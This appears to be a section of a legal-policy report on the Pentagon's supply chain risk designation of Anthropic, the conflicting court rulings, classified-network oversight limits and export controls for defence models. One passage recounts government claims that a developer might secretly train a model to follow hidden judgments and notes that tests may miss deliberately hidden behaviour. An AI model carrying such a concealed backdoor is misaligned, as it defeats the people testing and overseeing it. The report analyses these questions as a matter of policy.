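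On 20 July, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) described the proposed clause's new focus on protecting government data in language models. If GSA adopts this revision, a developer may be able to keep restrictions in its civilian contracts that the Department would require it to drop.

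## What can the government do to a developer that refuses its terms?

If a developer refuses the government's terms, officials can buy from someone else, end their existing agreements with the developer, or shut it out of the defence supply chain. They may also be able to order it to supply its model anyway. In early 2026 the Department threatened or used most of these measures against Anthropic. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results on whether the Department could exclude the company, and both rulings are in effect.

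### From not buying to forced supply

The mildest response is not to buy from the developer. Nobody in the Anthropic litigation disputed that the Department may choose its own AI suppliers. The main limit is the First Amendment, which gives contractors some protection against losing government work because of what they say on matters of public concern. An agency can still prevail if its interests as a customer outweigh the contractor's right to speak. It is unclear how far the government accepts this limit. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin asked the government's lawyer whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

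Ending an existing agreement hurts the developer more, but affects only that agreement. If an integrator such as Palantir has built the developer's model into its own system, the military can keep using the model under the integrator's contract.

The government can exclude a developer from federal contracts. The ordinary method is debarment, which normally requires officials to give the company notice and hear its side first. Other contractors generally may not give a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000, unless it is for a commercial off-the-shelf product. Congress has also passed two supply chain laws that let officials act faster and with less warning, and the Department used both against Anthropic.

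The strongest measure is compulsion under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government require companies to accept defence orders and fill them ahead of other work. This is fairly simple when the government wants more of something a factory already makes. It is harder when a developer objects to certain uses, because the government would have to make it sell on terms it has never offered, and perhaps retrain the model as well. Whether the Act allows this is untested.

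### The ultimatum and the refusal

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met and discussed the company's two remaining restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to an account the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Department would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions.

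Lin later found these threats inconsistent, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. The threats are easier to reconcile if the Department mainly feared that a supplier it relied on would let it down, because a customer can badly need a product and still distrust its maker. But the Department went on to cite the danger of sabotage, and it would be strange to force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying software.

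Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Department and other agencies that relied on it six months to phase it out. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out, although Amodei had already offered to help.

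Hegseth then posted an order on social media to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The post also barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this wider boycott.

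Civilian agencies obeyed Trump's order quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within a week. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its filter for nuclear weapons questions, paused work that used the company's models.

The Department completed its formal paperwork after the announcement. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, wrote a four-page memo arguing that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He wrote that the risk had grown as the company insisted on limits beyond the law and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. The same day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract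 and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The Department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical", and within 180 days. The D.C. Circuit's opinion dates this order to 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), while Lin's ruling gives 5 March. The order covered the Department's own systems and contractors' work for the Department.

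### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had based the designation on two statutes, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. The more recent statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, sends challenges straight to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. A company has 60 days from receiving notice to file a challenge, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. The older statute has no such rule. Anthropic challenged the part of the designation based on that statute in a federal trial court in California, together with Trump's order and Hegseth's boycott.

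| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence policy act for 2011 | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | Any person |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |
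| Result for Anthropic | Won on 27 August 2026 | Lost 2 to 1 on 25 September 2026 |

### Why Judge Lin struck down the designation

On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction restoring the situation before Trump's and Hegseth's posts. The injunction did not require the Department to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully changing suppliers. On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

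Michael had argued that Anthropic's restrictions amounted to an "operational veto" and that this alone met section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk. Judge Lin disagreed. In Lin's reading, Congress was concerned about hidden attacks, such as malicious code in a component, not a company openly arguing over a contract.

The Department's account of the danger also changed during the case. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not do this, because a deployed Claude model does not change, the company has no access to it, and the Department and its cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer the government's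 lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future version by secretly training it to follow the company's own moral judgments.

That fear has some basis, because tests may miss behaviour that a developer has deliberately hidden, and a company with strong moral objections has a motive that an indifferent supplier lacks. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings are hard to inspect, and it had found no sign that Anthropic planned sabotage. The Department had also given the company a top secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, while the same two restrictions were in force. Michael cited a question that an executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in one operation, but Amodei had told the Department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

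Lin found procedural faults too. Section 3252 requires the secretary to decide that "less intrusive measures" would not work, and to explain to Congress which ones the Department considered. Hegseth's letters contained no such explanation. The Department's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with the company at the time. Michael said that a reorganisation had made the research and engineering office responsible for assessing AI suppliers, but the Department had not changed the rule.

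The finding of retaliation depended on motive. Anthropic first had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government then had to prove it would have acted the same way without them. The government's lawyers said the Department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. They also pointed out that the company had campaigned on AI safety for years, and that the dispute began only when it refused to drop its limits.

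Lin replied that the limits had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. A designation first came up after the dispute had reached the newspapers, and the government acted the day after Amodei's public refusal. In his post, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of a critic. Michael's email of 4 March supports this, since officials who believed that Anthropic was a saboteur would hardly have been finishing a contract with it. The government argued instead that if the dispute had been about speech, it would have stopped negotiating after Anthropic's public statements.

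Anthropic also won on due process, because it had no chance to answer the accusations before the government acted. Lin relied partly on an August 2026 D.C. Circuit decision, in a case brought by the company Hesai, that the Department should have given Hesai notice and a chance to respond before listing it as a Chinese military company. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers, along with some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out the order.

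Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, accepted that judges may review national security decisions but thought Lin had given the Department's needs too little weight. He argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty for commanders when it "reserves control over lawful military uses". This is perhaps a better argument than the one about sabotage, because it does not depend on Anthropic doing anything in secret. It is also close to the argument that succeeded in the D.C. Circuit.

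### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion

In April, the D.C. Circuit had signalled some sympathy for the Department by refusing to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the Department's AI supply during "an active military conflict", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a database of court cases. They agreed instead to hear the case quickly.

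On 25 September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, ruled for the Department. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the main passages of the opinion and the dissent. The article is from CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court.

Anthropic had argued that section 4713 covers hostile states and other bad actors, and so requires some ill intent. Katsas looked instead at the ordinary meaning of the words. To "manipulate" a product can mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" it, and to "deny" something can mean "to decline to grant or allow" it. Neither definition requires malice or secrecy, so the majority asked "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

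Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests to choose targets. On the majority's reading, the developer has controlled how the product works and denied the military one of its functions, even if it announced the limit in advance or had good reasons for it. A practical argument for this reading is that an officer whose software does not work in battle is in the same danger whether a foreign spy or a conscientious engineer caused the failure.

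Katsas also wrote that courts owe the Department "more deference" in cases involving national security assessments. Applying that deference, the majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the Department's systems posed a risk covered by the statute. It also held that Hegseth had not violated any constitutional limits.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had called the designation a "spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, dissented. Henderson applied the same rules of interpretation, considered the law's history in Congress, and concluded that the law covers "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. Henderson warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor that is "willing and able to enforce" limits the Department considers unreasonable would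 certainly count as manipulating its product.

The disagreement is largely about the word "otherwise". In a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, "otherwise manipulate" most naturally means other acts of the same sort, which favours Henderson. The reference to extracting data gives Katsas some support, since a company can collect data openly and for harmless reasons. But if "manipulate" only means "control", the statute covers much ordinary software, because most licences limit what the customer can do. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for using a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind.

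The California and D.C. rulings can both be right about the two statutes, because section 3252 requires "an adversary" who would "subvert" a system and section 4713 is looser on both points. The constitutional findings are much harder to reconcile, because Lin found that the 3 March decision was unlawful retaliation and the D.C. Circuit found the same decision constitutional.

The judges also drew different conclusions from the unpredictability of AI models. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas and Rao suggested at the hearing that this unpredictability, combined with the government's distrust of the vendor, could justify the designation. Lin thought it proved little about Anthropic, since every developer's models are hard to predict.

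### What each ruling leaves in force

Lin's ruling removed the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's wider boycott. It also barred the agencies that had acted on Trump's order from carrying it out. Those agencies can buy Claude again, or decide not to for ordinary reasons. A defence contractor can use Claude in work unrelated to the Department.

The section 4713 exclusion remains, so the Department can keep Claude out of its own information systems and those that contractors supply to it. Lin could not remove the exclusion because only the D.C. Circuit may review it.

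On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported. It also argues that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Hegseth had acted at once, citing urgency, although the Department was still negotiating with the company.

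The court had apparently not ruled on the petition by 20 November. That day Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for that prediction, and even if the court agrees to rehear the case, the exclusion could stay in force for months, since the judges have already refused once to suspend it.

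The government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed the August judgment.

### How far the Department has moved away from Claude

The 180-day deadline for removing Claude fell at the start of September, and the Department did not quite meet it for classified work. Vincent reported that month that the Department was poised to move all its classified AI workloads off Anthropic's models by October, but it is not publicly clear whether it did. For replacements, it could turn to the other suppliers that had signed the classified network agreements in May.

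The two sides kept dealing with each other after the break. In April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department, began to deploy Anthropic's newer Mythos model. That month Amodei also met senior White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos. The government gave Lin no evidence explaining why it would want help from a company it considered an intolerable risk. Mythos may have been too useful to refuse, but that would support Anthropic's claim that officials did not really fear sabotage.

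There is also some doubt about whether the Department ended its own agreements with Anthropic. Clearinghouse records that it cancelled them in March, but the government's lawyers later argued in California that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts.

### What the rulings mean for other suppliers

While the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a supplier that limits the Department's use of its product cannot rely on openness about those limits to protect it. The Department's earlier consent may not protect it either, since defence agencies used Claude under Anthropic's two restrictions for about two years before Hegseth called the company a risk. The Department can avoid the California court next time by using section 4713, which limits the protection Lin's ruling gives. Her ruling would still help a supplier against measures outside that statute, such as a boycott by all military contractors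 or a ban across civilian agencies.

The ruling affects developers differently depending on how they enforce their limits. OpenAI runs its own filters, so on Katsas's definition it has more power to "deny" a function than Anthropic had through its contract. The Department accepted OpenAI's arrangement in February and has no obvious reason to challenge it now. But if a later secretary found the filters unreasonable, the majority's reasoning would apply to them at least as easily. Google faces less risk because it agreed to adjust its safeguards when the government asks. The ruling therefore penalises the technical controls that would do most to prevent misuse, and favours developers that leave the decision to the customer.

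Exclusion can also cost a supplier civilian sales. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue grew in the following months, though by then Lin's injunction was protecting the company from most of the measures. A developer with a smaller civilian business might not survive long enough to win in court.

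Contractors may also go further than the law requires. After the D.C. Circuit ruled, lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Stopping is a sensible precaution for a company that cannot easily separate its military work from the rest, but it restores part of the boycott that the government admitted it had no power to order.

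The Department has practical reasons not to use section 4713 freely. Replacing Claude took it at least six months, and it would soon run short of good models if it excluded every developer with a usage policy. But it can now do without any one supplier much more easily than it could in February, so a developer that wants usage limits has a weaker bargaining position than Anthropic had.

A developer could avoid the supply chain statutes by refusing military work from the start. Thayer accepts that a company may "decline its business" with the government. But the Department has threatened to use the Defense Production Act against a developer that would not sell on the Department's terms, and neither court had to decide whether the Department could do so.

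## How does classification limit what the developer and the public can check?

A developer that negotiates limits in a contract still has to check whether the military follows them. On a classified network, it depends on employees with government security clearances and on records that the government mostly owns. The public normally sees neither the work nor the records.

### Levels of secrecy

Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, American officials classify information as confidential if its release could damage national security, secret if it could cause serious damage, and top secret if it could cause "exceptionally grave damage". Even a person with a top secret clearance needs separate permission to learn about intelligence sources and some weapons programmes.

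The order applies only to information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. A commercial model therefore does not become classified when the Army starts using it, but the Army's questions and the model's answers may well be. Officials are not allowed to classify information to hide a crime or avoid embarrassment. This rule is hard to enforce from outside because people cannot easily challenge the classification of a document they have never seen.

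The Department grades cloud services by the information they may hold. DISA, the agency that runs the Department's networks, publishes the rules in its *Cloud Service Provider Security Requirements Guide* (2025). Level 5, where GenAI.mil operates, is for sensitive unclassified material, and the provider must keep it physically separate from private customers' systems. Level 6 is for information classified up to secret. A Level 6 service must run on dedicated machines in a building approved for classified work, and its management tools must stay inside the same closed system. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, that system may connect only to the military's secret network, and US citizens with security clearances operate Microsoft's version.

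DISA expects a Level 6 service to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial one, so the model used for secret work may differ little from the public one. But error reports and complaints about bad answers cannot freely leave a closed network, whereas a commercial service can send them straight to the developer.

Much less is public about Level 7. DISA's guide only covers levels up to secret, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes Level 7 as "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems.

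### Clearances and foreign investors

An employee who works with secret material needs a clearance and a reason to see that particular material. The government grants clearances after investigating a person's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, and normally only to US citizens. This excludes many AI researchers, so the people who understand a model best may be unable to examine its failures on a secret network.

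The company needs a clearance too, and an agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it. This "facility clearance" applies to the company, and keeping classified material on its premises requires a further approval. Vetting Anthropic took 18 months. A cleared company's most senior manager and its security officer, among others, must hold personal clearances. Other directors don't need one if the company formally excludes them from classified matters.

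Foreign investment complicates this. Under the federal industrial security rules, a company has a problem of foreign ownership, control or influence if a foreign investor could use its position to reach classified information or harm classified work. The company must disclose foreign holdings of 5% or more of any class of its shares, as well as foreign directors and substantial foreign debts or income. The remedy depends on the investor's power:

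- If the investor has a minority stake and no right to a board seat, a board resolution excluding it from classified information may be enough.
- If the investor has a board seat but not control, the company usually signs a security control agreement, which adds outside directors whom the government approves.
- If the investor controls the company, it must accept a stricter special security agreement or hand its voting rights to cleared American citizens.

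These rules affect frontier developers because they raise money around the world. SoftBank of Japan is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. Neither investment has kept the company out of classified work. Any protective arrangements the government required do not appear to be public.

### One request on a secret network

Suppose an analyst at a combatant command asks a model to read 4,000 secret intelligence reports and list everyone who met a suspected arms dealer. The list includes a dozen Americans.

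The analyst logs in at a terminal on the secret network, and the Department's system records who logged in and when. The request goes to an application, often an integrator's, and then to the model, so it may pass through several companies' systems on the way. When Claude first reached classified networks, Palantir operated the software platform and Amazon Web Services operated the cloud that hosted it, according to Fortune (2026). A filter may check the request or the answer. The list then appears on the analyst's screen, and the analyst pastes it into a report. The model's logs end there, so nobody could tell from them whether the analyst deleted the Americans from the list or opened files on them.

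The table applies DISA's rules to this request, though a contract can change who owns what. The last two rows concern the developers' own monitoring.

| Record | Owner | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| The request, the reports and the answer | The Department | Cleared staff with a need to know |
| The Department's own logs of its use | The Department | The same staff, and government investigators |
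| The cloud provider's logs of access, billing and attacks | The provider | The provider's cleared staff, and the Department as far as the contract allows |
| Claude Gov's risk scores | Not public | Not Anthropic |
| Results from OpenAI's filters | Not public | Probably cleared OpenAI staff |

A provider may not search the Department's data for its own purposes, and the Department is supposed to hold the only keys to stored data. A filter can still work because the service has to decrypt a request to answer it. But an engineer who wanted to reread the analyst's request a month later might need the Department to unlock it. Government investigators have easier access because the provider must be able to set an office's data aside for them to examine without the provider's involvement.

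### What a cleared engineer can report

Suppose OpenAI's filter flags the request, and an OpenAI engineer with a security clearance concludes that the command is compiling files on Americans. The engineer has signed a lifelong agreement to protect classified information and could go to prison for leaking it. Disclosing only a summary of the request would not protect the engineer, because a summary of secret material is normally secret too.

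The engineer could probably tell uncleared colleagues that the filter gives too many false alarms on long documents. But it would be illegal to tell them whom the analyst was asking about, and perhaps even that the command uses the model. So the safety team at headquarters might hear about a fault without seeing the case that revealed it, and would have to invent similar examples to fix it.

Cleared superiors with a need to know can receive the full details, but the board's access depends on which directors have clearances. OpenAI and Google hold their 2025 agreements through public sector subsidiaries, and the security rules allow a cleared subsidiary to exclude an uncleared parent from classified information. If OpenAI has done this, the parent's directors could not lawfully receive the details. A cleared executive could still recommend ending the agreement without giving the reason, but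 the directors would have to make an expensive decision with very little information.

An engineer who suspects a crime can also go to the Department's inspector general or, through approved channels, to Congress. These routes are less useful if the command has broken OpenAI's limits but not the law.

Anthropic knew even less, because it could not see the military's prompts. Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. According to Biddle, Amodei did not know.

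A developer in that position can ask its customer or the integrator, but this proved risky for Anthropic. After the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, a senior official said the company's question about Claude's role had "caused real concerns" in the Department, according to Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026). SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* reported that Anthropic said it had not discussed specific operations with industry partners outside routine technical conversations.

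The Department's reaction is understandable, because a supplier that asks about a secret raid may be preparing to object to the next one. But if officials treat such questions as hostile, a developer without logs has no safe way to learn how the military uses its model.

Google employees who opposed classified work warned in an open letter that harmful uses of Google's models on isolated networks "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them", The Next Web reported. Google replied that it was providing access to its commercial models, including on its own infrastructure, and called this a responsible approach, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. Running the model on its own machines could give Google more records than handing over a copy would, but on a secret network only its cleared staff could read them.

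### Can OpenAI verify its own limits?

OpenAI says it can "independently verify" the Department's compliance through its cloud-only deployment, filters and staff with security clearances. The company says it initially stayed out of classified work because its safeguards were not ready.

The filters are the strongest part of this case. They can screen a request before the model answers it, so OpenAI may discover some breaches without waiting for the Department to report them. But a filter might well pass the analyst's request about the arms dealer, because the request looks like ordinary intelligence work and any misuse of the list would come later.

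Human oversight is harder to rely on. The Intercept points out that the Department has more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff, and that OpenAI has not explained how its experts would oversee them. Far fewer people use the classified networks, but they probably still far outnumber OpenAI's cleared staff. The engineers OpenAI places with military units are also there to help those units use the system, and they may be reluctant to report a headquarters they have spent months helping.

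The Department also controls much of what OpenAI would need for a check. It owns the requests and answers, and it decides which programmes a cleared employee may access. If it withdrew an engineer's access, OpenAI could become unable to see the use it wanted to examine. The agreement may guard against this, perhaps in the "System Oversight" section that the government blacked out. Under the published terms, OpenAI can probably detect some violations, but only while the Department cooperates, so "independently" is too strong a word.

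Some former officials doubted that even a well-placed observer could act. One who had worked on military AI asked The Intercept whether a one-star general could report a misuse without the defence secretary "moving them around". Brad Carson, the former Army under secretary whose political group Anthropic partly funds, doubted that the Department would call it "surveillance" if a model built dossiers on private citizens from federal and commercial databases. If Carson is right, an OpenAI engineer could see this happen and be unable to report it as a breach that both sides would recognise.

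Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept that only publishing the contract would make clear what OpenAI had agreed to. He thought OpenAI and the Pentagon might understand the contract differently. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national security chief, had promised to explain the terms more fully, but later told a critic on X that she did not accept that she had to share the wording.

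Mulligan also wrote that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to obtain or analyse commercially available data at scale. A declassified 2022 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence contradicted her, because it described the government, including the Pentagon, collecting such data. Outsiders could correct the mistake because the government had released the report. They cannot check claims about how a model behaves on a classified network unless officials release the relevant records.

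### Secrecy in research

Secrecy rules also affect what scientists can publish. A company researcher who gains access to the most sensitive intelligence must agree to submit for government review any later writing that might draw on it, even after leaving the job. Some researchers may find it easier to avoid the subject. A standard defence contract clause also requires contractors to get approval before releasing unclassified information, but it is narrower because it covers information from a particular contract. An OT agreement contains such a clause only if the two sides include one.

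The government can also keep a private invention secret. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency finds that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor not to disclose the invention. The order lasts a year, and the government can renew it repeatedly. Inventors can claim compensation. The law probably has little effect on model weights, which developers protect mainly as trade secrets, but it could affect a company that tries to patent a new chip or a method of breaking codes.

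Nuclear weapons information has the strictest rules. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons as "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. The information is secret even if no official has marked it, so lawyers call it "born secret". The government reads the Act as covering even what a private person works out from public sources. The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

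Under this law, an AI developer's safety team could create Restricted Data on an ordinary office computer. A model trained only on public texts might combine them into a weapon detail that is still secret, and a team testing for this might not recognise the detail without government help. Whether the law covers machine-written text is untested. Anthropic therefore had a good reason to develop its nuclear classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration. But outsiders cannot fully check the classifier's accuracy if they are not allowed to know which details it is meant to catch.

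National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in 1985, made classification the proper way to control federally funded fundamental research. The government may not restrict the conduct or publication of such research if it is unclassified, unless a statute such as an export control law allows the restriction. Before the directive, some officials had wanted to restrict unclassified papers because they worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American universities.

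NSDD-189 protects universities in programmes such as AI Forge much more than it protects frontier developers. Its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary research and product development. Most of what a developer learns while building a model is proprietary, and the company may keep it secret for commercial reasons without a government order. A finding about a military model can therefore stay hidden even if no official has classified it. The directive is also presidential policy, so a later president could withdraw it without asking Congress.

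### What secret tests add and what they cost

Secrecy has advantages for testing. An open laboratory cannot check a model against actual weapon designs or the current methods of a foreign intelligence service, because it has no lawful access to them. Secret test questions are also less likely to end up in a model's training data, which would let the model score well by having seen the answers. If a test reveals a weakness, publishing it immediately could help an enemy exploit it before anyone fixes the model.

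Classification means that fewer people can find mistakes in a test. Even in the public AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA had to correct its count of planted flaws after announcing the results. If a classified test contained a similar error, the few people with access might miss it, and outsiders could not correct for it. The testers may also share an interest in a good result. The developer wants to sell the model, and the office that ordered it wants to show that the project was worthwhile.

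Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute is more critical of the risk forecasts that developers give the Department. She told Biddle that the forecasts so far offered little evidence and stressed dangers that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. The public cannot judge whether the classified briefings are any better. She wants independent assessors to do this work.

Independent assessors could check classified tests without making everything public. For example, cleared staff at a federally funded research centre could repeat a secret test and publish the method, the number of questions and the overall error rate, while keeping the questions classified. For a narrow technical question, such as how often a filter misses requests about nuclear weapons, this would provide much of the value of outside review. It would reveal less about how commanders use a model, because the Department usually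 has the strongest reasons to keep secret the details that matter most, such as who the target was and what happened next.

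## Which export rules apply to models built or adapted for defence?

Export law may stop a developer from selling a military model abroad or letting some of its own engineers work on it, even when nothing about the model is secret. The United States has two sets of export rules. A domestic sale to the American military is not an export under either set, but the work a developer does for that sale can change which set covers the model.

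The State Department runs the stricter set of export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Exporting defence articles, technical data or defence services normally requires a licence or an exemption. Defence articles are items on the US Munitions List, such as missiles and fire control equipment. Technical data is the information needed to design, make, operate or repair them. According to eCFR's *Technical data*, part of the government's online code of regulations, it also includes software "directly related" to defence articles and classified information about those articles. A company provides a defence service if it helps foreigners to make or use defence articles, gives them technical data, or trains foreign forces (eCFR's *Defense service*).

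The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These cover ordinary commercial goods and "dual-use" goods, which have civilian and military uses. Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the country, the buyer and the intended use. Most commercial software needs no licence for most customers.

A company checks the Munitions List first. According to Casemine's *Order of review*, an item is on the list if an entry names it, or if a catch-all paragraph covers it as "specially designed" for something listed. If neither applies, the company checks the Commerce Department's list, starting with the "600 series" of less sensitive military items.

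### What "specially designed" means

The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the "specially designed" test, which is nearly the same in both systems, as "catch and release". The ITAR version, in eCFR's *Specially designed*, catches software if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for a function that the Munitions List describes. It also catches any software for use in or with a defence article, a category so broad that it would include a spreadsheet program on a warship.

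The definition then excludes much of the software it initially covers. Software is excluded if it does the same job as software already in use with civilian products. It is also excluded if the developer made it for general purposes, or knew while making it that both military and civilian products would use it. To rely on either of these last two grounds, the developer needs documents from the time of development, such as contracts or marketing plans, so it cannot build a model for the Army and later claim that it was meant for civilians. A company that is unsure can ask the State Department for a formal ruling.

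### Deemed exports and foreign staff

A "deemed export" is a release of controlled technology to a foreign national within the United States. The law treats it as an export to that person's country, so a conversation in a San Francisco office can require a licence. American AI laboratories recruit from all over the world, so export rules can determine who joins a project.

The EAR considers only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, whereas ITAR counts every country where the person has held either, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains. If an engineer was born in China, became a Canadian citizen and now works in California on a temporary visa, Commerce would treat a release to that engineer as an export to Canada. The State Department, which normally refuses licences for China, would treat it as an export to both countries.

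These rules do not cover US citizens, permanent residents or refugees. A green card would therefore solve the engineer's problem, though classified work would still normally require citizenship.

### One model in three steps

Suppose a developer sells a general model that describes photographs. The Army buys it unchanged to sort pictures of damaged trucks. It then pays the developer to tune the model on drone footage until it can recognise enemy rocket launchers. Finally, an integrator connects the tuned model to a system that aims artillery.

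The definition of "specially designed" does not mention AI models, and neither department appears to have ruled publicly on a tuned model. The answers in the table come from applying the general tests, and those in the middle column are the least certain.

| | Sold unchanged | Tuned on drone footage | Built into the aiming system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely legal status | EAR | Unsettled: EAR or ITAR | ITAR for the system, and probably for the tuned model |
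| Foreign staff | Most can work on it | Some may need a licence to handle the footage or the tuned weights | None without a licence or an exemption |
| Sales abroad | As before | Fairly free if the EAR applies and the model is outside the 600 series | Only with a State Department licence or an exemption |

The Army's purchase does not change the export status of the unmodified model, which depends on how the developer made the software. The developer still has to be careful when helping foreign armies. Brown University's *Defense Services* warns the university's academics that training a foreign military unit can be a defence service even if they use only public information. The State Department (2024) proposed extending the definition to more kinds of military and intelligence assistance, but the June 2026 text of the regulations did not include the change.

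Tuning raises separate questions about the data and the model. Unclassified footage of another country's launchers is probably not technical data, because nobody needs it to build or operate an American weapon. The repair manual for an American fighter's engine clearly is technical data, and a foreign engineer could not prepare it for training without a licence. If a model tuned on that manual could repeat passages from it, giving a foreign customer access to the model might release technical data, whether or not the model itself is controlled. The law is unsettled on models that might repeat such passages but have not yet done so.

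The tuned model's export status may depend on the developer's records. If they show that it planned from the start to sell the same vehicle recognition to insurers or road authorities, it could argue that it intended the model for both civilian and military markets. A contract that covered only the Army's targets would weaken that argument. The question matters in practice because Anthropic planned to tune prototypes on military data under its 2025 agreement. A developer that owns the tuned model outright may still need permission to export it.

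The aiming system is easier to classify because fire control equipment is on the Munitions List. The tuned model is software for use in that system, and the more closely the developer fits it to the job, the harder it is to argue for its release from export controls. The base model should keep its commercial status outside the weapon, since it is also used for the same work in civilian products. Developers therefore have a reason to put military tuning in an adapter (a small separate set of weights), hoping that export controls on the adapter will not extend to the base model.

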